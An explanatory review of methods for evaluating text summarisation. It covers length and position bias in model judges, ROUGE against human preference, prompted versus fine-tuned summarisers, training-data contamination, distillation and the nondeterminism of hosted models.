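| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without the length correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail was enough to make it beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time. Claude 2.1 with the prompt asking for more detail also scored well above GPT-4 with the standard prompt.

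The controlled figures come from a logistic regression, a formula that turns a sum of effects into a probability. In simplified form it is

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction)

The first term is the model's general strength, the middle term is the effect of length, and the last allows for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra word counts for less than the first. φ is fitted separately for each model. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. For example, with a model term of −0.5, φ of 1 and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted win rate on an average instruction is 57%, compared with 38% at equal length.

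The length-controlled win rates also matched people's choices better. Their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the plain win rates. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). These comparisons did not test summarisation, where the source text and the requested length limit how much a model can usefully add.

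GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still won only 41.9% of the time after the correction. Leftover bias may explain part of this low win rate, but some concise answers probably did omit something useful.

### Order, authorship and the judge's prompt

A judge can still be biased in other ways when the summaries are the same length. Zarei and colleagues brought all the summaries to the same length, then showed each pair in both orders and required the judge to pick a winner each time. The judge chose the same position both times, so its two verdicts contradicted each other, for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on which judge was used and how the prompt was laid out.

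The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better.

When judges rated each criterion separately, allowing a verdict of "equal" and having the judge analyse each summary before comparing them cut these contradictions by 44–65%. However, most verdicts became ties, and the same summary won in both orders for only 9–29% of pairs. Verdicts on informativeness still often contradicted each other (a median of 43% of pairs, against 4% for fluency), because two 80-word summaries can contain quite different facts.

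Judges may also favour their own text or that of other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that models prefer their own text, but later evidence is mixed. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries. In Dubois and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Opus's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 43.3% when it judged itself, 40.4% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 47.5% when Mistral Large judged. All three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order.

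The preference for model-written summaries over human ones seems stronger. To limit the effect of length, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) picked reference summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked models for about 100 words in *Blind to the Human Touch*. Nine small judge models, with 1 billion to about 12 billion parameters, rarely chose the human summary. Nearly all of them preferred the model's summary most strongly when it shared the fewest words with the human one.

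That could be a bias towards a style common to language models, or it could be a fair judgement, since the CNN/DailyMail references are only highlights joined together. Fang and colleagues didn't compare the choices with those of human readers, so their study doesn't show which.

Finally, the judge's own prompt can change the ranking. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, compared gpt-3.5-turbo's ratings of news summaries, on a scale of 1 to 5, with those of experts. The table shows how closely the two sets of relevance ratings correlated, first across systems' average ratings and then across different summaries of the same article.

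| Judge's prompt | Systems | Summaries of one article |
|---|---|---|
| Short request for ratings | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| With definitions of the criteria | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| With definitions and step-by-step instructions | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Short request, with the role of human annotator in the system message | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The step-by-step instructions came from the original guide for human raters, and with them there was almost no agreement about which systems were better. A current judge may be much less sensitive to the prompt, but one that agreed with people under one prompt still needs checking under another. Gao and colleagues' figures are a reason to check the ranking of systems as well as individual ratings.

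### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched lengths | Every system writes to the same length | Changes the summaries being tested; equal length doesn't mean equal information |
| Length bands | Compare summaries of similar length, then average the results | Unstable when a band contains few summaries |
| Regression on length | Estimate the score at equal length | Can remove credit for useful content; unreliable when systems' lengths never overlap |
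| Length beside every score | Readers see both figures | Gives no single ranking |

The most direct remedy is to compare summaries that are actually the same length, but the choice of target length can also affect scores. *Summarization with Precise Length Control* (2023) notes that the earlier length-controlled systems it compares all used each reference's length as their target when reporting ROUGE. Its own models also scored higher with the reference length than with a length they predicted themselves. A fixed target for the whole dataset, such as 50 words, avoids giving a system this advantage.

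Testing at several fixed lengths is more informative than testing at one, and it needn't require new references for each length. *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (2018) found that references of a single length could evaluate summaries of several lengths about as reliably as references written for each length, at least on the datasets it studied.

Comparing summaries within length bands avoids altering them but requires a large sample. The version that Dubois and colleagues tested has two bands, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers, and averages the win rates from both. If a chat model's summary is longer than BART's for 98 of 100 articles, the other two articles determine half of its score.

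This also makes bands easy to exploit. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This raised the length-balanced win rate by 40.8 points, although the answers were far worse. The regression was vulnerable too, because it attributed the losses to the answers' short length. It gave the truncated answers a win rate of 25.9%, compared with 3.7% without any correction. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

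Regression also needs the systems' summaries to overlap in length. If one system always writes 30 words and the other always writes 90, regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the system. Any estimate at equal length is then a guess, because the two systems never wrote summaries of the same length.

The right remedy depends on who sets the length in practice. The town council's newsletter has a fixed amount of space, so it can't use a system that wins by writing twice as much, and the right comparison is between summaries of the same length. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary without naming a length lets the model set it. A longer summary that adds the cost and the start date may then be better, and correcting for length would discount the details that made the reader prefer it.

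Reporting the length works in both cases. A useful minimum is the average length and its spread for each system, the average length of the references, and ROUGE precision and recall as well as F1. On F1 alone, the two summaries scored against the 23-word reference get 0.50 and 0.36. Their recall (0.52 and 0.65) and lengths (25 and 60 words) show that the second covered more of the reference but was more than twice as long.

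## Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned summariser

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues asked ordinary news readers to choose between summaries by GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), BRIO and T0. GPT-3 and T0 were both prompted, but T0's training data, like BRIO's, included CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

GPT-3 might already have been trained on the articles in the standard test sets, so the researchers used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022. They recruited 60 readers in the US for the CNN articles and 60 in the UK for the BBC articles. Three readers per article picked the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed, and explained their choices. The researchers prompted GPT-3 for three-sentence summaries of the CNN articles and one-sentence summaries of the BBC articles. The table shows the percentage of articles for which a majority chose each system, next to the system's ROUGE-L score.

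| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | CNN, ROUGE-L | BBC, best | BBC, worst | XSum, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.71 | 57% | 15% | 20.60 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.44 | 20% | 56% | 41.04 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.46 | 30% | 29% | 35.84 |

Among readers, GPT-3 beat the runner-up by 22 percentage points on CNN and 27 on the BBC, although its ROUGE-L score was about 7 points below BRIO's on CNN and 20 below it on XSum. For the BBC style, readers ranked the systems in the reverse order of their ROUGE scores.

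The researchers calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each test set, but collected the votes on summaries of newer articles. They saw no difference in the quality of GPT-3's summaries between the two groups, and the change of articles could hardly explain a 20-point gap.

GPT-3 nearly always kept to the sentence limit, but its longer sentences made its CNN summaries about nine words longer than BRIO's. To test whether the extra length earned it more votes, the researchers compared how much longer GPT-3's summary of each article was with how many more votes it received. The correlation was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. Even for CNN, length accounts for only about 3% of the variation in votes (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

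This check shows only whether GPT-3 did better on the articles where its summary was longest relative to the runner-up's, so it would miss a steady advantage from being slightly fuller on nearly every article. Length clearly mattered for T0, whose CNN summaries had about 40 words, against 68 for GPT-3. Readers often gave shortness as a reason for ranking T0's summaries last.

The researchers also gave BRIO help that an ordinary user would not have. Because XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, BRIO was not trained on complete articles. When it was given complete BBC articles, it failed badly on about 30% of them, with outputs such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers found these failures by hand and looked through BRIO's lower-ranked candidates for something better. If they found nothing, they deleted the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again.

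The second repair often led to factual errors, and readers who ranked BRIO last mostly complained of misleading or incorrect information. The repairs prevented some nonsensical output but may have made BRIO's summaries less accurate, since the opening of a news story usually contains the main facts. The CNN result is therefore the cleaner comparison.

Reference-free metrics did no better than ROUGE. Goyal and colleagues tested seven that compare a summary only with its article, and none ranked the systems as readers did for both styles. GPT-3's CNN summaries scored low for factual accuracy on several of these metrics, although the researchers rarely found errors when they read the summaries. Scores tended to be lower for summaries that reworded the article more.

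### The quality of the references

BRIO may have lost because it learned from poor examples. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues compared the reference summaries with the output of ten prompted models and two fine-tuned ones, using 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. In the table, "tuned GPT-3" is the largest instruction-tuned version, and the examples are articles with their reference summaries.

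| System | CNN/DM, faithful | CNN/DM, coherence | CNN/DM, relevance | XSum, faithful | XSum, coherence | XSum, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-3, no examples | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Tuned GPT-3, five examples | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |
| Original GPT-3, no examples | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Original GPT-3, five examples | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 |
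| PEGASUS | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

The references scored lower on every measure than BRIO and PEGASUS, the two systems trained to imitate them. On CNN/DailyMail, the main problem was that the joined-up highlights lacked coherence. One summary of a story about a handbag didn't mention the brand until the end, and left its connection to the rest unclear.

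The XSum references have low faithfulness to the article text, but they can still be true. Each reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, which can contain a name or figure that appears nowhere else in the article. Once the dataset removes that sentence, nothing in the remaining text supports the fact. A model trained on thousands of these pairs learns to add details that aren't in its input.

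Five examples were enough to produce the same behaviour in the tuned GPT-3. Its XSum summaries became more coherent, but the share that was faithful fell from 0.97 to 0.77. On CNN/DailyMail, the examples made little difference to the tuned model. They raised the original GPT-3's faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99, because without them it often failed to write a summary.

The ratings also support the claim that instruction tuning matters more than size, although the smallest tuned model did score lower. Among the tuned models prompted without examples, the one with about 6.7 billion parameters matched the one with 175 billion for relevance on CNN/DailyMail (4.59 and 4.60). The smallest, with about 350 million, scored 4.26 there and fell further behind on XSum, with 3.87 against 4.34 and 4.28 for the 6.7-billion and 175-billion models. All the models tested without examples came from OpenAI, and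 the researchers had to infer the sizes and training of the tuned ones.

Poor references also make ROUGE less reliable. On XSum, Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so systems with higher scores tended to be less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues used new references written by freelance writers, the correlation became positive. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L matched relevance fairly well, with a tau of 0.72, but ROUGE still overrated the fine-tuned systems relative to the prompted ones. Among prompted models, a lead of more than five points usually corresponded to better human ratings. ROUGE is therefore safer for comparing two chat models than for comparing a chat model with a system trained on the references.

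References did better in a smaller study. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, had students compare references from XSum and a Reddit dataset with summaries by four models. The references came out best in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. This is slight evidence against the much larger study, because each combination had only three unpaid raters and the models included Dolly, a weak open model from 2023. It does suggest that even a flawed reference can be better than a poor model's summary.

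### A match with freelance writers

To compare the tuned GPT-3 with good human summaries, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 per summary. The writers summarised 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. GPT-3 was asked for only 25 words, and its summaries averaged 52.0 words, against 53.2 for the writers. Matching the actual lengths matters more here than giving both sides the same instruction, because readers see only the summaries.

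Readers who compared the summaries without knowing their origin liked the two kinds equally overall. They agreed on individual pairs little more often than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). Each reader consistently preferred one kind, but these preferences cancelled out across the group.

The judges' preferences were partly about style. The passages GPT-3 copied from the article averaged 12.1 words, while those the writers copied averaged about two. One writer who reworded heavily also served as a judge and preferred GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time, so people may not want to read the kind of summary they would write.

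This comparison did not include a fine-tuned summariser. Zhang and colleagues left open whether one would beat a prompted model if it were trained on summaries as good as the freelancers'. Goyal and colleagues believed it might, given a large enough collection of such summaries.

### Unequal information and unequal tuning

BRIO had learned the style of the references in training, while Goyal and colleagues told GPT-3 only how many sentences to write. They deliberately left other traits uncontrolled, such as how CNN/DailyMail references tend to draw on the start of an article.

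This difference favours BRIO on ROUGE and GPT-3 in preference tests. ROUGE measures resemblance to the references, so BRIO benefits from having been trained on them. In a preference test that doesn't define quality, BRIO still writes in the style it learned, whether or not readers like it. GPT-3 may also have had its own advantage, since Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that its training could have included people's choices between summaries.

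A supporter of prompting could reply that the comparison reflects real use, since anyone can change a prompt in a minute, while a new style for BRIO requires a new training set. This is a good argument for someone who wants a readable news summary. It is much weaker for an organisation that wants new summaries to match the thousands it already has, because the system is then meant to produce summaries that resemble the references.

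Putting examples in the prompt reduces the imbalance, but five examples are still far fewer than a full training set contains, and the XSum result shows that the model can copy their faults as well as their style. If the examples are good and both systems learn from the same collection, a few-shot prompt is a closer match to fine-tuning than a zero-shot prompt, because it tests how well the model picks up a style rather than what a user gets from an instruction.

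Tuning can be just as uneven. If a researcher tries ten prompts on a chat model and runs BART once with its published settings, only the chat model has been adapted to the new test. BART's developers had already tuned it on held-out examples from the dataset, but only for that dataset's articles and references. BRIO's failures on complete BBC articles show how badly such a system can perform when the input changes slightly. An even test would give both systems the same development articles and the same number of attempts. It would also count repairs made by hand, since the researchers who replaced BRIO's failures were in effect tuning it on the test articles.

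A more basic requirement is to test both systems on the same articles, and many papers don't meet it. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers from ChatGPT's first year that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on language tasks of all kinds. Of these, 101 made no comparison with an open model or another method. Another 88 compared systems on different samples, typically ChatGPT on a small random selection and the other systems on the whole test set, which leaves 23 with an equal comparison.

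Some of the samples had only 10 to 50 examples. Balloccu and colleagues calculate that with ten right-or-wrong answers, a difference must exceed about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. They advise researchers to rerun every system on the same data instead of copying scores from earlier papers. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, a 2025 benchmark, does this with summaries of the same English documents by fine-tuned BART and mT5 and by six other language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

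### Test articles in the training data

A chat model may also have an advantage because it has already trained on the test set, since old news datasets are easy to find on the web. Aly and colleagues excluded commercial models partly because their training data was undisclosed.

In 2023, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on text that people typed into the ChatGPT website, so researchers who tested the model there could have added test data to its training data. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers and found that researchers had used the website for 90 of them, entering about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. These included almost the entire SAMSum test set. Other summarisation datasets were less exposed, and for 11 of the 13 in the review, researchers had entered no more than half of the relevant examples.

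The review has no evidence of what OpenAI did with the text, so exposure doesn't prove that a model was trained on it. Some researchers included the correct answers in few-shot prompts or when they used ChatGPT as a judge. But even an article without its reference summary could help a model, because the researchers supplied it together with an instruction for the task.

Testing a model for contamination is difficult. One method gives it the beginning of a test example and checks whether it can supply the rest. This detects only text that the model has more or less memorised, and some services block output that closely matches their training data. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the model was not trained on the test data.

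Contamination can't explain the main findings from 2022 and 2023. It should raise a chat model's ROUGE scores, yet ChatGPT trailed the best fine-tuned system by about 15 ROUGE-1 points on SAMSum in Laskar and colleagues' tests. Readers also preferred GPT-3 on articles too recent to be in its training data. The risk is more serious when two systems score nearly the same, or when researchers test a new model on an old dataset. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark of scientific summaries, acknowledges that the newer models it tests may have trained on some of the test papers.

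Recent articles are a good defence against testing a model on text it saw in training, but only while they are newer than its training data. The 2022 articles that Goyal and colleagues used were new to GPT-3 but are now four years old, so a test of a 2026 model needs a newer collection.

### Is summarisation "almost dead"?

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) argued in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* that chat models had made most conventional work on summarisation unnecessary. They compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human references and fine-tuned systems on five tasks: summarising single news articles, groups of articles, dialogue and computer code, and writing summaries in a different language from the source. Each task had 50 new texts and two raters, who compared every pair of summaries. The raters consistently preferred the OpenAI models' summaries to those from both the humans and the fine-tuned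 systems.

Pu and colleagues did not use the strongest fine-tuned systems available. For news and dialogue, they used BART, T5 and PEGASUS but not BRIO, which scored higher than PEGASUS on Goyal and colleagues' news tests. They give neither their prompts nor the average summary lengths, but they say that the fine-tuned systems wrote summaries of a fixed length while the chat models wrote more when the source contained more. Length could therefore explain some of the preference.

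In one example, BART summarised only the first of four stories in a television transcript, while GPT-4 covered all four. BART's 1,024-token input limit may have cut off the other three, so the example isn't clear evidence that BART leaves out stories it receives.

The human-written summaries in the comparison were also weak. Pu and colleagues built their news and dialogue datasets the same way as existing ones, so the reference summaries had the usual faults. The "human summary" of one broadcast, for example, was just three headlines in a row.

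They also counted sentences with unsupported or incorrect information:

| Task | GPT-4 | Human references |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 |
| Groups of articles | 5 | 62 |
| Summaries in another language | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 |
| Code | 9 | 46 |

The two large differences are in summaries of groups of articles and of code, where 73% and 89% of the human errors, respectively, were statements that the source didn't contain rather than statements it contradicted. Some of these may be true facts that the writer knew from elsewhere. Including them is still a fault if a summary has to stick to its source, but it is a different fault from contradicting the source.

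The study is good evidence that readers in 2023 preferred chat models' summaries to web highlights and to those of a few older systems. It didn't compare the models with careful human summaries or with a system trained on such summaries, so it can't show that the models had no room to improve.

### The reply from 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result with much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and EU laws. Three people rated the summaries of each of 1,820 sources without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, then ranked the summaries overall.

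The human references ranked above the models in 66–90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. They led by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because raters who make a single overall choice can overlook missing content when the writing is fluent. That can't be the whole explanation, since their own raters also preferred the human summaries overall.

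The choice of references is probably more important. The summaries of novels came from editors and those of laws from the EU, so many of the references were written as summaries. They were also shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, so a preference for longer text can't explain their success.

Better prompts reduced the human summaries' lead over the models' but didn't remove it. On a subset of 120 sources, the researchers measured how often people preferred the human summary to the models' for each quality.

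| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 75% | 74% |
| Detailed instructions | 71% | 68% |
| List the main claims, then write | 66% | 65% |
| Write a draft, then correct it | 69% | 64% |

The researchers also checked whether the models had benefited from seeing the references in training. They had 81 crowd workers write new summaries, and the lead of human summaries over the models' summaries in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. This could mean that contamination had helped the models, or only that the new summaries were better than the old ones.

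Some features of the test favoured the human-written summaries. The reference for a recorded talk was the abstract of the research paper, written by people who knew far more than the talk contained. The factual checks gave credit for true statements from outside the source, but four of the five prompts barred the models from adding any. The models could also generate at most 1,024 new tokens, which could be tight for a model that reasons before it answers.

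The raters agreed far more than those in earlier studies, with an alpha of at least 0.70 on every quality. This is partly because only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test of agreement with experts, and the researchers excluded raters whose ratings later diverged from the others'. The remaining raters' judgements are probably closer to an expert's than to a casual reader's.

Liu and colleagues' results undermine the claim that chat models have surpassed people at summarisation, but they don't show that fine-tuned summarisers would do any better, because the study didn't test any.

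### Fine-tuned systems in recent tests

Fine-tuned systems still lead prompted models on ROUGE in at least one recent test. *BLooP* (2026) reports scores for very short summaries of scientific papers, based on their abstracts. A fine-tuned BART scored 43.3 on ROUGE-1, against 35.4 for Llama 3.1 and 35.3 for Mistral, both prompted zero-shot. Changing how the models choose words raised Llama's score by only 0.7. Both prompted models are small and old by 2026 standards, and BART had the usual advantage of learning from reference summaries.

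ROUGE may not measure newer models well. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) tested summaries across several languages and kinds of text. GPT-4o averaged 26.0 on ROUGE-1 without examples, barely ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo at 25.2. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that prompted models can compete with fine-tuned ones on this task.

No one yet seems to have asked readers to choose between summaries of matched length from a current chat model and from a summariser trained on carefully written references. That test would settle the original question.

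### Small models trained on larger models' summaries

Developers can also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a small model on summaries that a large chat model writes from prompts, a process called distillation. This avoids the poor reference summaries collected from the web, but the small model can learn the larger one's faults.

Thulke, Gao and colleagues, in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning of Small LLMs for Length-Controllable Telephone Call Summarization*, applied it to customer-service calls and other phone conversations. GPT-4 summarised 2,231 simulated calls, each with five prompts drawn from a set of 20. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B on the 11,155 results along with general instructions. A model judge scored the summaries of 50 other calls in percentages:

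| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, general instructions only | 60.0 | 13.1 | 41.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Meta's chat version | 63.3 | 24.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4's summaries | 84.4 | 35.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 88.9 | 30.5 | 70.7 |

The small model came close to GPT-4 on faithfulness and conciseness and beat it on completeness. Its improvement over the other two Llama models is large enough to be convincing. The near tie with GPT-4 is less certain, because the judge was GPT-4o, a model from the same company as the teacher, and no people rated the summaries.

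Training also affected how well the model followed length instructions. When trained only on general instructions, it complied with 44% of requests for 50 words and 68% of requests for 100. After the researchers added summaries from a single default prompt to the training data, compliance fell to 0% and 28%. Including summaries written to several lengths raised it to 56% and 60%. A model trained on thousands of summaries of one kind may keep writing that kind regardless of the prompt.

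A larger model's summaries can be better training data than an expert's. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compared the two for Qwen3 models on court opinions. Training on 1,000 summaries from a larger model improved every small model over its zero-shot version. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, it also gave better results than training on expert summaries. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well as with expert summaries when trained on one larger model's summaries, and slightly worse when trained on the other's. The scores measure how well a summary covers the important legal arguments, so they don't show that lawyers would prefer the results.

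The method also works for recordings. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small model trained on GPT-4o's text summaries outperformed GPT-4o when both worked from audio. GPT-4o had an easier task when it generated the training summaries, because its input was text rather than audio.

Fine-tuning, including distillation, has limits. *SAUCE* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 covered less of a conversation than the full model, though it also added fewer unsupported details. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), fine-tuning on hospital records raised Mistral-7B's ROUGE-1 by only 0.74% and made Llama worse on most measures. The study points to limits on how much text the models could read and write, and more training can't help a model summarise parts of a record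 it hasn't received.

### Size and cost

A large model doesn't always beat a small one given the same kind of prompt. In *BOE-XSUM* (2025), a test of very short summaries of Spanish legal notices, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters outscored Llama 2 with 70 billion. A likely reason is that Llama 2 wrote much longer summaries. Across all the models, the correlation between average length and BERTScore was −0.82. The two best models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 16.7 and 19.0 words, close to the references' 17.

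*Not too long do read* also found that some smaller models wrote one-line scientific summaries closer to the human ones than larger models did. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output came closer than a larger Llama 4 model. Like ROUGE, this comparison measures how much summaries resemble human ones, not which ones readers would prefer.

Whether a prompted or a fine-tuned model is cheaper depends on how many summaries someone needs. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues spent about $150 on roughly 2,600 GPT-3 summaries, or 6 cents each, while Zhang and colleagues paid their writers $4 per summary. A fine-tuned model needs training data, and Thulke and colleagues had to buy over 11,000 GPT-4 summaries to get it. The town council, with one newsletter to fill, would not recover that expense. A call centre might, since it needs the same kind of summary every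 time and its agents can spend around 10% of call-handling time writing up their calls.

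## Repeating a result from a hosted model

Anyone can download a fine-tuned summariser such as BART, so a researcher can run the exact model from an old paper. Most leading chat models are instead hosted, which means that the provider keeps the model on its own servers and users reach it through a website or an API, the interface that programs use. If a researcher sends the same article and prompt to a hosted model twice, the two summaries will often differ. The cause may be the random choice of tokens, the server's arithmetic or a change in the model, and fixing one does not fix the others.

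### The random choice of tokens

Suppose a model has written "The council approved a new flood" and four tokens could come next. Temperature changes their probabilities by this formula, where T is the temperature and pᵢ is the probability of token i at a temperature of 1:

new probability = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barrier | 83% | 60% | 43% | 63% |
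| defence | 14% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| wall | 2% | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| scheme | 1% | 5% | 12% | 0% |

The last column shows a second setting, top-p, which removes the least likely tokens. It keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches the chosen value. "Barrier" and "defence" together reach only 85%, so top-p also keeps "wall" and removes "scheme".

Small chances of a different token add up over a whole summary. If the most likely token had a 95% probability at each of 64 steps, about the length of a 50-word summary, the model would pick it every time in only about 4% of runs (0.95⁶⁴). After the first different token, the model continues from the new wording, so the rest of the text can change too.

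At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory every rerun gives the same output. Liu and Demberg used this setting in their test of lay and expert summaries, as many researchers did in 2023.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the answer. Language models keep more digits, but they add up thousands of terms to get each probability. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

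*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, attributes differences between repeated runs to the size of the batches in which a server processes requests. Each batch combines requests from many users, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. A server that processes exactly the same set of requests gets exactly the same numbers. Many people instead blame the graphics chips (GPUs), which run thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. According to the article, this is not the cause when a language model writes text.

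To measure the effect, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It wrote 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

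The researchers then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from 26 seconds to 42, even after some tuning. A user of a hosted model can't make this change, because it requires control of the server.

In the Feynman test, a 50-word summary would have ended before the first difference. But the test used only one prompt, and a summary could reach a near tie much sooner. Longer texts give the model more chances to diverge. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, a guide to the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, says that requests with a larger output cap generally give less repeatable answers.

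The 2025 conference paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could significantly alter a model's responses, even when the model always chose the most probable token. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference at an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. A hosted model may write hundreds of hidden reasoning tokens before a short summary, so two summaries from the same prompt could differ from the first word onward.

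### Seeds, fingerprints and missing settings

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. With the same seed and the same probabilities, a model picks the same tokens even at a high temperature. The seed doesn't guarantee the same tokens if the server's arithmetic has changed the probabilities.

OpenAI added a seed setting to its API for two models in November 2023. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), it promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs". Each reply came with a system fingerprint, a code that identified the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings used to produce it. OpenAI expected its updates to change this code a few times a year.

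Researchers could therefore tell from a new fingerprint that something had changed, but a matching one didn't guarantee the same text. In 2024, Microsoft wrote that it was "not uncommon" for replies to vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both matched. OpenAI has since archived its guide. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported that the seed was listed as deprecated in the older Chat Completions API and was missing from the newer Responses API.

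Many current models no longer accept a temperature setting either. The table combines the rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as of late 2026.

| Models | Can a developer set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude 4.7 and later, including Fable 5.2 | No; older API versions accept only the default value |
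| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Only through API versions older than 21 October 2026 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol always reason, so OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 would also prevent users from setting a temperature for them. Temperature is also restricted on Amazon's cloud, where, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0.

A researcher therefore can't repeat a 2023 experiment at temperature 0 on most of the leading models. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, but no prompt can make the choice of tokens repeatable. On those models, the researcher can only run the test several times and report the spread. Researchers can still set any temperature on open-weight models they run on their own machines.

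### When the model changes

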